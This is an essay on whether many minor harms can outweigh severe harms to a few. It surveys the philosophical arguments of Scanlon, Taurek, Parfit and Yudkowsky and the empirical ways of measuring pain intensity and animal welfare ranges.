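# Can minor harms to many beings justify severe harms to a few?

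## The choice between many small harms and a few severe ones

In moral philosophy, the problem of aggregation is whether small harms to many individuals can together outweigh a severe harm to one or a few. For example, one person is about to suffer an hour of agony, and N other people are each about to have a mild ten-minute headache. A bystander can prevent either the agony or all the headaches, but not both. Neither the agony nor the headaches will have lasting effects. If N is 1, nearly everyone would prevent the agony. It is much less clear whether that answer should change if N is a thousand, a billion, or any other number, however large.

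Ordinary judgement supports adding up small harms and benefits across people in some cases but not in others. An undated draft paper, *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, begins with an example of each. When a playground could go in either of two parks, it plainly matters that more children would use one of them. But when a stagehand collapses just before the curtain rises at the opera, it seems wrong to carry on with the show to spare the audience a short delay, and just as wrong if the audience is enormous.

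The stagehand case is a variation on one from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), usually called the Transmitter Room. Electrical equipment has fallen on a man named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers cannot free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and many people are watching a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), who quotes the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, thought that some members of the Harvard philosophy department might agree, but that the example fails as an appeal to common moral conviction. One of his readers made the more useful objection that Jones would escape a harm, while the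 viewers would only miss a benefit. Someone could therefore side with Jones because harms matter more than missed benefits, without having a view on whether harms or benefits to different people can be added up. The headache case avoids this objection because both sides face pain.

The other famous case is far more extreme. In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, asked his readers which they would prefer: fifty years of torture for one person, or a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it, so 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27 (about 7.6 trillion), and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion 3s high. Yudkowsky held back his own answer at first. In a follow-up, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), he accepted that two separate occurrences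 of a harm are exactly twice as bad as one. In the comments he stood by choosing the torture, adding that he had ruled out car crashes and other distant consequences of the specks. People still argue about the case, and in March 2026 Bentham's Bulldog defended the same answer in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*.

The dust specks are a flawed test, though. A reader may think a speck is too slight to matter morally at all, in which case any number of specks still adds up to zero. That reader can reject the torture and still believe in adding up every harm that does matter. Even a mild headache is harder to dismiss in this way.

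### Worse, ought and may

Suppose N is a billion. One can ask whether a billion headaches are worse than an hour of agony, whom the bystander ought to help, and whether he may put somebody through an hour of agony himself if nothing else would prevent the headaches.

These questions can have different answers. A person might think the billion headaches are worse and still think the bystander ought to spare the one, who has far more at stake than any of the others. Another person might say that the bystander should prevent the headaches when the agony comes from an illness, but must not cause the agony himself. Only a strict consequentialist, who holds that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, has to give all three questions the same answer.

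The two famous cases bear on different questions. Jones was injured by accident, so Scanlon's case concerns whom to help. Yudkowsky asked which of two things his readers would prefer, which comes closest to asking which is worse. In a later summary of his post, however, the choice is between "torturing one person horribly for 50 years" and putting the specks into people's eyes, and the question is what the reader would do. That is a different question, because a reader could prefer the world with one torture victim but refuse to be the torturer.

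A being's welfare is how well or badly its life goes for that being, and a harm is anything that leaves its welfare lower than it would otherwise have been. A claim is a moral reason to decide in a being's favour that comes from its stake in the choice. Some writers call this a "complaint". Aggregation means combining the harms or claims of different beings into one quantity that can be compared with another. Someone can aggregate harms when judging which outcome is worse without aggregating claims when deciding whom to help.

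The idea of a claim owes much to Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) explains that the grounds for rejecting a principle must come from how it affects particular individuals. Jones can object to the shocks, and each viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of football, but nobody can object to the viewers' total loss because nobody suffers it. The grounds need not concern welfare, since a person can also object to unfair treatment that does him no other harm. Not every moral reason rests on a claim. Scanlon allows that there may be serious reason not to flood the Grand Canyon, but denies that people owe this to one another.

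### Three ways to combine harms

Most answers to the headache case belong to one of three families. The first is full aggregation, on which enough small harms can outweigh any finite harm. If an hour of agony is R times as bad as one headache, the headaches are worse once N exceeds R. The second is the lexical threshold view, on which no number of harms below a certain level of badness is as bad as one harm above it. If agony lies above that threshold and a mild headache below it, N makes no difference. The third is limited aggregation, on which harms to different beings may be summed only if they are large enough compared with the harm on the other side. A claim large enough to count against a competing claim is called relevant. A mild headache is presumably not relevant against agony, though it may well be against a slightly worse headache. Brown (2019), in *Is close enough good enough?*,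 examines a version of limited aggregation called the Close Enough View.

A lexical threshold and limited aggregation thus both favour the person in agony, however many people face the minor harms. The two views differ when the harms are nearly equal. If one person faces a harm just above the threshold and a million people each face a harm just below it, the threshold view still favours the one person. Limited aggregation favours the million, because the harms are close enough in severity for the number of people to settle the matter.

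### Taurek and Parfit on whether numbers count

John Taurek went further than any of these positions by denying that numbers count even when the harms are equal. Lawlor summarises Taurek's best-known case in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*. A rescuer has one supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it, while five other people need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek saw no obligation to do so and suggested flipping a coin, which would give all six the same chance.

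Taurek's reason was that losses in separate lives do not form a sum. In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) wrote that many people's minor headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". He also would not call the deaths of the five worse than David's without saying for whom they would be worse. In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) explains that, on this view, five people's headaches are no worse than a sixth person's equally painful headache.

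Derek Parfit replied a year later in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). Taurek believed that a person may protect himself from a small loss rather than protect a stranger from a greater one, and that a third party may do for him what he may do for himself. Parfit showed that these beliefs together imply that a bystander has no duty to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another stranger's minor pain. So Taurek's argument does not protect the person in agony, because even when N is 1, the bystander could prevent the headache instead and do nothing wrong. Parfit answered that the permission to favour oneself is agent-relative, meaning that it belongs only to the person whose loss it is. A man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life because the arm is his, but a rescuer who stands to lose nothing has no such permission.

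Parfit then took up the claim that suffering has no sum. A person might reasonably judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse to go through than one migraine, meaning that the headaches involve more suffering. If fifty different people each have one of the headaches, and each headache is about as bad as before, the total suffering is about the same. Saying this does not assume that anyone feels all fifty at once. C. S. Lewis had argued that a sum of suffering does not exist because nobody suffers it. Parfit asked why Lewis required only that a single person feel the sum, and not also that they feel it at a single time. With that further requirement, one person's suffering at different times would not add up either.

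This seems enough to show that a sum of suffering is intelligible, but not that the sum matters morally. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* challenges that second claim with an analogy from a posthumous paper by Taurek. Two people's weights add up to a combined weight, but their sprinting abilities don't add up in the same way. A runner who takes twenty seconds for a hundred metres and another who takes nineteen don't together amount to anything comparable with Usain Bolt. The draft proposes that the moral significance of what happens to people is like sprinting ability, or like curiosity or surprise, because it depends on complex features of each person's point of view. The analogy looks weakest for something as simple as a headache. In discussing shrimp, whose interests may amount to simple pains, the draft replies that a quantity that can't be summed in some cases can't be summed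 in any. That reply works only for someone who already accepts that the complicated cases can't be summed.

Taurek's view also faces a formal objection. Suppose that a drug can save both Aaron and Alex, who need half each, or Betty, who needs all of it. On Taurek's view, saving only Aaron is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving both Aaron and Alex. If "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that the relation carries over from the first outcome in such a chain to the last, then saving only Aaron is at least as good as saving both him and Alex. But saving both is better for Alex and worse for nobody, so even Taurek should call it better. Muñoz considers several replies and concludes that Taurek has to give up transitivity. He thinks the view can survive this, provided that an outcome's value has a separate dimension for each person instead of being a single number.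 But "better" then no longer means "containing more goodness", which most people will find hard to accept.

Parfit did not conclude that the headaches must outweigh the more severe harm. He considered a very similar case. Yesterday many people had a day of agony, while another person, Z, had a day of minor pain. Today a rescuer can save either Z from a day of agony or each of the many from a day of minor pain. The case includes yesterday's agony because otherwise one could favour Z simply for being the worst off, without asking whether the minor pains should be added together. With it, anyone who is not helped will have had one day of each.

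Parfit assumed that a thousand of the minor pains would be worse for Z himself than the agony. He argued that if minor pains can make the outcome worse within one life, it is hard to see why enough of them could not do so across different lives. A defender of a lexical threshold would reject the assumption about Z. Someone who accepts it but still wants to help Z, however many others would suffer the minor pains, can agree with Taurek that pains in different lives never combine. Alternatively, they can give up consequentialism and accept that, in Parfit's words, "the urgency of moral claims does not always correspond to the badness of outcomes". Z's claim could then be the most urgent even though the pains of the many are worse in total.

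Parfit left open which of the two to choose. The second option requires giving up much less, since it still allows one to believe that a million people's suffering is worse than one person's, and that a rescuer should help the million when the harms are equal. Taurek had objected that saving the larger number fails to show equal concern for each person. Parfit thought that it does show equal concern, because each person counts for one, and so more people count for more.

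### From the case to a decision

The number of beings who suffer a minor harm can be very large outside philosophers' examples too. Insects vastly outnumber people, so if harms simply add, even a small chance of slight suffering in each insect could outweigh many human interests. Future people may also vastly outnumber those alive now. And a superintelligent AI, meaning a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task, could apply a single rule for combining harms to more decisions than people could check.

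Deciding any of these cases, including the headache case, takes five steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

1. Define suffering, and so settle whether a mild headache that its owner hardly attends to is a case of it.
2. Measure it within one life, by asking how much worse an hour of agony is for a person than ten minutes of headache.
3. Compare it between lives. One person's headache may be worse than another's, and an insect may feel nothing at all. Parfit noted that some economists officially regard such comparisons as senseless even between people, and if they are right there is nothing to add.
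4. Combine the harms or claims on each side by some rule.
5. Ask what the result permits: whether the bystander may let the one person suffer for the sake of the others, and whether he may make that person suffer.

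## What counts as suffering and how to measure it in one life

Whether a dust speck in the eye adds to total suffering depends on what "suffering" means, and writers on the subject use the word in at least four ways.

The broadest definition based on experience counts any unpleasant feeling as suffering. *Pain Intensity Categories*, a guide from Welfare Footprint, a research group that estimates how much farm animals suffer, comes close to this. It uses "Pain" for any felt negative state, including hunger, fear and frustration. Other writers count an unpleasant experience as suffering only if the being wants it to stop. This excludes the burn of a very hot curry for someone who finds it unpleasant but still wants more. A narrower definition covers only distress above some intensity, as in everyday speech, where an itchy ankle doesn't count as suffering. The widest definition covers any loss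 of welfare, even one that is never felt, such as years of life a person never gets or wishes that fail without her knowing.

| Meaning of "suffering" | Dust speck | Painless death in one's sleep | Years of mild boredom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unpleasant feeling | Counts if it feels unpleasant at all | Does not count | Counts |
| An experience the being wants to stop | Counts if the person wants it gone | Does not count | Usually counts |
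| Distress above some intensity | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count unless it deepens |
| Any loss of welfare | Counts if it leaves the person worse off | Counts | Counts, along with what the person missed |

The dust speck is the hardest case to classify. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Emile Torres, a critic of Yudkowsky, who describes it as an "almost imperceptible discomfort". If the speck causes any discomfort, it causes a tiny amount of suffering on the broadest view of experience, and otherwise it causes none.

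Boredom is never severe at any one moment, so a threshold on momentary intensity excludes it even if it lasts for forty years. A threshold on the total over a whole life might include it. Anyone who uses "suffering" for severe distress therefore has to say whether they mean severe at a given moment or severe in total. But a sum of bad experiences leaves out death, which most people think of as one of the worst things that can happen to someone. Including death requires a common unit for pain and lost years.

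Everyone agrees that the agony in the headache case counts as suffering. It seems better to count the headaches too, by defining "suffering" as any experience that is bad for the being that has it. Restricting the word to severe distress would exclude the headaches before we compared them with the agony, which would settle the case by definition. If no number of headaches should outweigh the agony, we can build that openly into the rule for combining harms.

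### Scales and durations

Suppose three runners finish a race. Knowing only who came first, second and third gives an ordinal scale, which ranks things without showing how far apart they are. If a clock on the wall read 2:20, 2:30 and 2:50 as they finished, those readings form an interval scale. The gap between the last two runners was twice the gap between the first two, but dividing 2:50 by 2:20 would be meaningless. A ratio scale needs a true zero, which here is the start of the race. If the race began at 2:00, the runners took 20, 30 and 50 minutes, so the last runner took two and a half times as long as the winner.

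Saying that one pain is "a thousand times worse" than another requires a ratio scale of pain, with zero at no pain, or an interval scale of welfare. An interval scale is enough because a harm is a difference between two levels of welfare, and differences on an interval scale have ratios. Harms on an ordinal scale can't be added. Such a scale can rank an hour of agony as worse than a headache, but it can't show whether two headaches or two million would be as bad as the agony.

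A measure also needs a rule for combining intensity with duration. The simplest, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, multiplies the two. *Universal Suffering Units (USU)* (2025), a preprint, proposes raising a 0–10 intensity rating to a power p before multiplying by time, with the unit set so that a typical attack of kidney-stone pain equals one. The formula itself gives no basis for choosing p, which strongly affects how mild and severe pain compare. If a headache rates 2 and agony rates 10, a minute of agony is 5 times as bad as a minute of headache when p is 1, 25 times when p is 2 and 125 times when p is 3. A ratio of 1,000 needs a p of about 4.3.

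Multiplying by time may also be wrong. Pain can distort the sense of time, and prolonged pain can make later pain worse. Health economists have found that some people would accept a severe illness for a while but would rather be dead than endure it beyond a certain point, which suggests that the later months are worse. The headache case avoids part of this problem because neither pain has lasting effects. An hour of agony may still be worse than sixty separate minutes of it, since the person can't recover in between.

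### Asking people to trade

One way to compare pains is to ask what people would give up to avoid each. In a time trade-off, researchers ask a patient how much of her remaining life she would give up to be free of her symptoms. If she thinks nine years without back pain are as good as ten years with it, she values a year with the pain at nine-tenths of a year without it.

Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, who work on the Welfare Footprint method, looked for studies of people who were in pain or had recently been in pain, and found very few. In a study of low back pain, severe pain was 12 times as bad as mild pain. In a study of chronic pain, mild pain scored 0.04 and severe pain 0.26 when patients answered on paper, which makes severe pain 6.5 times as bad. In face-to-face interviews the scores were 0.16 and 0.27, which makes it only 1.7 times as bad. It is hard to put much trust in either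 ratio when the result depends so heavily on how patients are asked.

Time trade-offs fail most obviously with small harms. A patient may refuse to give up any of her life to avoid a ten-minute headache. The headache then gets a score of zero, so no number of headaches can add up to agony. She may believe that, or she may just be unable to take seriously the idea of trading away a few minutes of life.

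Asking people to choose between two pains avoids bringing death into the comparison. Women who were in labour, or had recently given birth, chose between two hours of pain at 9 out of 10 and eighteen hours at 1 out of 10. If the ratings were a ratio scale and badness were the rating times the hours, the options would be equally bad, since both come to 18. The women as a group preferred the long mild pain, which suggests that a 9 is more than nine times as bad as a 1. They also preferred two hours at 5 to one hour at 10. But there were only 37 women, and roughly a third of them would have taken the two hours at 9. Some of that third may have wanted to get the pain over with. Others may find a 9 less than nine times as bad as a 1, in which case no single ratio holds for everyone.

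Memory can also distort how people judge their suffering. When doctors prolong a painful procedure by adding a stretch of milder pain, patients later rate the whole procedure as less painful, although it contained more pain. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule, because people judge a past experience largely by its worst moment and its last one. Someone who compares a remembered agony with a remembered week of headaches may therefore give little weight to how long the headaches lasted.

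Another standard way to compare pains is to ask people about gambles. Suppose a woman must choose between a certain ten-minute headache and a gamble that carries some risk of an hour's agony but otherwise causes no pain. If she is indifferent when the risk is 1 in 6,000, and if she weighs outcomes in proportion to their probability, then the agony is 6,000 times as bad for her as the headache. Both conditions are doubtful, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 60,000, and a cautious person may dislike the gamble itself. If she refuses every risk of agony, however small, her answers give no finite ratio, though in daily life she may well accept such risks to relieve a headache, for example by crossing a road to buy aspirin.

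Researchers can also measure pain by how much money people want for enduring it. Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* describes experiments in which more than 300 volunteers felt a mildly painful stimulus and either rated it or named the payment they would want to feel it again. The research team concluded that the payments were more reliable than the ratings. But a pound means less to a rich volunteer than to a poor one, and prices for the same pain can also shift with the setting. In *The aversive value of pain in human decision‐making*, a study of choices between brief pain and money, the price of a given pain depended on the range of rewards on offer, which shouldn't happen if people have a fixed exchange rate between the two. The effect of pain on choices was also quadratic, so it rose faster than the pain level.

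These experiments cause pain well short of agony, because no ethics board would approve more. People who answer questions about agony therefore have to rely on memory or, in most cases, imagination.

### Disability weights

Public health agencies combine illness and death on one scale, the disability-adjusted life year. It counts a year lost to early death as 1 and a year of illness as a fraction of that, called the disability weight. Researchers often estimate these weights by describing two people with different conditions to members of the public and asking which person is healthier.

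This question is about health, which makes it a poor measure of suffering. In the 2010 weights, which *gbds 2010 disability weights* reproduces, the terminal phase of cancer, kidney disease or liver disease has a weight of 0.519 without medication and 0.508 with it. The difference of 0.011 is smaller than the weight for ear pain, which is 0.018. Taken literally, this means that an earache is a bigger loss of health than going without medication while dying. The uncertainty ranges around the two terminal weights overlap almost completely, so the exact difference is unreliable, but it is hard to believe that a scale of suffering would put them so close together.

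*The Tango of Ethics*, a book on the ethics of suffering, points out that the average disability weights level off at about 0.6 or 0.7, and that a condition can cause terrible suffering but get a low weight if patients function well between attacks. Conversely, anencephaly, in which part of the brain is missing, is completely disabling but seems to involve no suffering. Weights are also capped at 1, so with ear pain at 0.018, no condition can count as more than about 56 times as bad as an earache. Disability weights are therefore close to useless for the headache case, because the scale rules out any larger ratio in advance.

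### Counting hours in four categories

Chickens can't answer surveys, so Welfare Footprint sorts their pain by its effects on behaviour and the body. The categories are:

- **Annoying:** the animal can ignore the pain most of the time, and it carries on as normal.
- **Hurtful:** the animal is aware of the pain most of the time and does less of what it would like to do, but it can still eat and forage.
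- **Disabling:** the pain is continuously distressing, takes priority over almost everything else and prevents most enjoyment.
- **Excruciating:** the pain is unbearable even for a few seconds, as in severe burning, and the animal may risk its life to escape it.

Researchers estimate how long an average animal spends in each category and report the four totals separately. For example, lameness causes an average broiler chicken about 224 hours of Hurtful pain and 54 hours of Disabling pain, according to Welfare Footprint. If the slaughterhouse sets its electrical stunning bath to protect the meat, the average bird also spends about 70 seconds in Excruciating pain. The stunning would be worse than the lameness only if Excruciating pain were nearly 3,000 times as bad as Disabling pain if Hurtful pain is ignored, or over 14,000 times as bad if Hurtful pain is as bad as Disabling pain.

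Turning the question round seems to be the method's main strength, because nobody has to know the true ratio, only whether it lies above or below the point at which the decision changes. The group adds that its figures leave out further effects of lameness, such as infection and lost sleep, and that including them would raise the required ratio further.

The categories form only an ordinal scale, and the boundaries between them are unclear. A mild headache that a person can mostly ignore but that goes away with aspirin fits one criterion for Annoying pain and one for Hurtful pain. According to the guide, painkillers should remove Hurtful pain but do nothing for Annoying pain. At the severe end of the scale, small errors in duration matter a great deal. Schuck-Paim and colleagues imagine an animal that spends ten minutes in each category. If Excruciating pain is between 10 and 1,000 times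 as bad as Disabling pain, the ten minutes of Excruciating pain make up more than 90 per cent of the total, and an error of a few minutes in that category would outweigh all the pain in the others.

Some groups want a single number anyway. AIM (2024), an organisation that helps people found new charities, introduced the suffering-adjusted day, which equals one day of Disabling pain for one human. Its 2025 model implied that Excruciating pain was about 1,000 times as bad as Hurtful pain. By one reader's calculation, AIM's 2026 model implies a ratio of only 48, so 16 hours of Hurtful pain would be as bad as 20 minutes of Excruciating pain. The reader thought that practically everyone would choose the 16 hours, which seems very likely to me given how the guide defines Excruciating pain. AIM replied that it had struggled to find numbers it was satisfied with.

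### Are pain scales compressed at the top?

Everyone who uses a 0–10 pain scale has to fit everything from a stubbed toe to the worst pain they can imagine into ten points. If they use the scale linearly, a 10 is ten times as bad as a 1. Qualia Research Institute's *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* argued in 2019 that the scales are logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the intensity. If each step doubled it, a 10 would be 512 times as bad as a 1.

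The institute tested a version of this idea in a small survey, published with a co-author from the University of Derby as *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023). After removing bots and joke answers, the researchers had 97 respondents. Each rated their most painful and second most painful experiences on a 0–10 scale, then wrote how many times worse the most painful one had been. Half said it had been at least twice as bad. Among the 65 people with consistent answers about pain, 86 per cent gave a number larger than the ratio between their two ratings. For example, someone who rated the experiences 10 and 8 might say the first was twice as bad, although 10 is only 1.25 times 8.

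That is decent evidence that people compress the top of the scale. The paper then argues that if the worst pain is twice as bad as the runner-up, about six more doublings would make it a hundred times as bad as the mildest. This argument is much weaker, because a person's worst experience could easily stand out from many roughly equal ones, and the survey has no data on the rest of the range. The survey also relied on memory, which is biased towards the most intense moments.

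Some evidence points the other way. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing, has argued that people use scales linearly by default because it makes them easier to understand. In its pilot survey, 56 per cent said they did so, although the survey was about how people evaluate their lives, not about pain. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* suggests that a "kink" in the scale could reconcile the two results. The scale may be roughly linear up to 8 or 9, with intensity rising another tenfold or more between 9 and 10. This fits what little data there is, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

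A study of hospital patients found a steeper rise in intensity. Patients judged the intensity of pains described by words such as "weak", "moderate" and "excruciating", and the researchers numbered these categories from 1 to 8. For pain after surgery, the judgements followed the curve *y* = 0.99*x*^2.99, where *x* is the category number, so the top category scored 496. For cancer pain, the curve was flatter and the top category scored 94. Schuck-Paim and colleagues took this to mean that Disabling pain might be 94 to 496 times as bad as Annoying pain.

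In *Short agony or long ache*, a discussion of their review, one reader pointed out that the lowest category in the original study was no pain at all. If Annoying pain corresponds to "weak", the third category, the same curves give a ratio of only about 8 to 19. A more basic objection in the discussion was that the numbers from 1 to 8 are just labels, and "severe" and "excruciating" may be much further apart than "weak" and "mild". Adding or removing a word would change the shape of the curve without changing anybody's pain. Schuck-Paim agreed that the categories were only ordinal, and said the aim had been to find the distances between them.

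The largest estimates come from laboratory experiments. People have judged the strongest electric shocks in an experiment to be over 3,000 times as bad as the mildest, and the worst heat pain, from a surface at 51°C, to be between 4,000 and 25,000 times as intense as the mildest, at 43°C. These ratios depend heavily on how close to zero the mildest pain was rated, because small changes in a number near zero greatly change the result of dividing by it. A mild headache is much worse than heat that has only just become painful, so the ratios would be smaller if measured against a headache. In another heat experiment, people's ratings on a sliding scale, but not their numerical ratings, correctly predicted which temperature they would pick as twice as intense as 47°C. So people may be able to judge ratios between moderate pains, at least with the right rating method.

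Severe pain is probably worse than its rating suggests, but nobody knows by how much. Estimates of how many times worse severe pain is than mild pain range from under 2 to 25,000, and the studies defined "mild" and "severe" differently.

### Harms too small to notice

All these methods rely on differences that somebody can detect. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a case where nobody can detect any single difference. A thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any one turn, but is in severe pain by the end. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims end up in the same severe pain, yet no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers, and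 thought that they act just as wrongly as before.

If an unnoticeable increase in pain were always no increase, a thousand of them would add up to nothing, and the victims would still be in mild pain at the end of the day. But they end the day in much worse pain, so a person's pain can get worse without the person noticing. Even if most turns of the switch do nothing and a few do all the damage, each torturer still risks causing a real increase, and the average harm per turn is the same. Measures of pain that rely on self-reports can therefore miss real differences that are too small for a person to notice.

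The case supports the dust speck argument less than one might expect, because the thousand turns all affect one victim, who is already in pain and ends in severe pain. Each dust speck lands in a different person's eye, and if that person doesn't feel it, there is no pain for it to make worse.

### The headache case in numbers

Suppose a minute of agony is *r* times as bad as a minute of headache, and the badness of each pain is proportional to its duration. Then an hour of agony is as bad as 60*r* minutes of headache, or 6*r* ten-minute headaches. The values of *r* in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured the ratio for these two pains.

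| A minute of agony compared with a minute of headache | Ten-minute headaches as bad as an hour of agony |
|---|---|
| 10 times as bad | 60 |
| 1,000 times as bad | 6,000 |
| 100,000 times as bad | 600,000 |

We can also work backwards, as in the chicken example, to find how large *r* must be for the agony to be worse. Suppose that harms to different people simply add up and that every headache is equally bad. The agony is then worse than a thousand headaches only if *r* is more than about 167. That is in the middle of the range researchers have reported, so better measurement could change the answer. For a billion headaches, *r* would have to be more than about 167 million, over 6,000 times the largest laboratory figure. Real agony is worse than anything in a laboratory, so we can't rule out a ratio that high, but no existing study comes close to supporting one. Anyone who would still help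 the one person rather than the billion will probably have to argue that no finite ratio captures how much worse agony is, or that harms to different people don't simply add up.

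## Comparing suffering between people and between species

The figures for the headache case assumed that every headache is equally bad, although each belongs to a different person. What people say about their own pains can't support that assumption. Suppose Anna and Ben each judge that an hour of agony would be 6,000 times as bad as their own ten-minute headache. Their answers each compare pains within one life, so we can't tell from them whether Anna's headache is as bad as Ben's, and nobody can feel both headaches to check. If Anna felt every pain ten times as intensely as Ben, she would still give the same answer, because the ratios between her pains would be unchanged.

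People still routinely compare such pains by analogy. Anna and Ben have similar nerves and brains, and when their heads hurt they both wince, lose patience with noise and look for aspirin. If one headache felt ten times worse than the other, something would have to cause the difference, and it is hard to see what could in two bodies so alike. This doesn't prove that their headaches are equally bad, but anyone who claims that one is far worse has to assume a large hidden difference without evidence.

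Analogy is less useful for comparing suffering when people react differently. If Anna rates a sprained ankle at 8 and Ben rates his at 4, she may be in more pain, or she may just use the scale differently. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2022) calls this problem underdetermination: the same data fit more than one conclusion. A rating, a limp or a raised heart rate depends on both what someone feels and how that feeling shows. To compare two individuals, a researcher has to assume either that they feel the same or that their feelings show in the same way.

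Ordinary differences in how intensely people feel pain matter little when adding up a billion headaches, because some sufferers will feel more than average and others less. They matter more for the one person in agony, because her pain is not averaged with anyone else's. If she feels pain half as intensely as most people, half as many headaches would equal her hour of agony. A bystander who knows nothing about her can only assume that she is typical.

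### Two quantities for animals

The assumption of similarity is harder to defend for species less like humans. A pig has a mammal's brain and squeals when it is hurt, but it can't describe what it feels. A salmon doesn't squeal. A bee has a differently organised brain, and few people could tell from its movements whether it was in distress. *The Welfare Range Table* points out that researchers rely on indirect signs even with humans: behaviour, bodily changes and speech. With most animals, they have only behaviour and bodily changes.

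Researchers are uncertain both about whether an animal has good or bad experiences at all, which they express as a probability of sentience, and about how intense those experiences can be. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have, usually expressed as a fraction of a human's. An animal with a 50 per cent chance of being sentient, and a tenth of a human's range if it is, has an expected range of 0.05. So does an animal that is certainly sentient and has a twentieth of a human's range. But hurting the first animal may do no harm at all, so someone who dislikes multiplying values by probabilities may want to treat the two cases differently.

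A welfare range also measures only the difference between the best and worst welfare an animal can have. Researchers must separately estimate where a caged hen or a lame chicken currently falls within that range.

### How the Moral Weight Project works

The most thorough attempt to estimate welfare ranges comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders. Its Moral Weight Project covered eleven farmed species. *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) reports the results.

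Nobody can measure the intensity of a chicken's pain directly, so the team began with what pain and pleasure might be for. They may help animals learn, let them compare different options on a common scale, or mark some things as good and others as bad. On any of these theories, an animal that learns, chooses or represents the world in richer ways might also have a wider range of feeling. The team searched the scientific literature for more than 90 traits that could serve as proxies for this range. These included parental care, taste aversion and reversal learning, which is the ability to drop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another.

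Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the team turned these traits into numbers:

1. Specialists judged whether each species has each trait. "Likely yes" became a probability between 75 and 100 per cent, "lean yes" 50 to 75, "lean no" 25 to 50, and "likely no" 0 to 25. The team treated "unknown" as absent.
2. A computer drew at random, 10,000 times, which traits the species has. Traits that the team felt confident about counted five times as much as the others.
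3. A formula turned each total into a score, and the program divided this by the human score, on the assumption that humans have every trait.
4. The team adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more per second than humans do. The evidence for this is how fast a light can flicker before an animal sees it as steady, and the team put the chance that this matters at 28 per cent.
5. The program multiplied each result by the animal's probability of sentience.
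6. The team repeated this with eight formulas or sets of traits, added a ninth model that simply compared numbers of neurons, and gave all nine equal weight.

The result depends heavily on the formula used in the third step. Suppose an animal has half of the traits, and all of them count equally. Using the total directly gives the animal a range of 0.5, while cubing it first gives 0.125. Another model divides the traits linked to feeling by those linked to thinking, so an animal with a simple mind can have a wider range than a human.

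The table shows the estimates for six of the species, on a scale where a human is 1. The three columns on the right already include the probability of sentience.

| Animal | Probability of sentience (mean) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.93 | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bee | 0.47 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0.43 | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
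| Black soldier fly | 0.29 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0.08 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The intervals mostly reflect disagreement between the models, not measurement error. The low figure of 0.005 for pigs comes from the neuron model, which divides the number of neurons in a pig by the number in a human. When Duffy left out that model, the interval for pigs ran from 0.199 to 1.069, and the one for chickens from 0.086 to 0.892. She also warns that the intervals don't cover doubts about the method as a whole.

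The median can mislead for some of the smaller animals. Duffy gives shrimp a median of 0.029, slightly different from the published one, and a mean of 0.19. The mean is much higher because a few models produce very high values. Calculating expected value requires the mean, which gives a shrimp more than six times as much weight as the median does.

Rethink Priorities found some of its own results implausible. For example, bees score higher than salmon, which have a median of 0.056. The team let this stand because it had no principled way to correct the scores. A likely reason for the ranking is that the team had no earlier estimate of the probability that salmon are sentient, so it used the one for crabs, which left salmon at about 0.45, level with bees.

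Rethink Priorities called the figures "placeholders" and stated its considered views separately. Assuming that the animals are sentient and that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, it is 65 per cent confident that humans and the vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of one another. On the same assumptions, it is 60 per cent confident that all the invertebrates it studied are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one is not.

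### What the estimates assume

The first assumption is hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. If friendship, achievement and freedom also make a life go better, humans may have more to gain and lose than these figures reflect. Rethink Priorities thinks that dropping hedonism might lower its estimates for animals by about two thirds, but not by much more, because experience matters greatly on most other theories too. One reader replied that the reduction could be far larger for someone who puts a high value on life itself. That disagreement matters little in the headache case, where only pain is at stake.

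The second assumption, known as unitarianism, is that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. The third is that pleasure and pain are symmetrical, so an animal's worst state is as far below neutral as its best state is above it.

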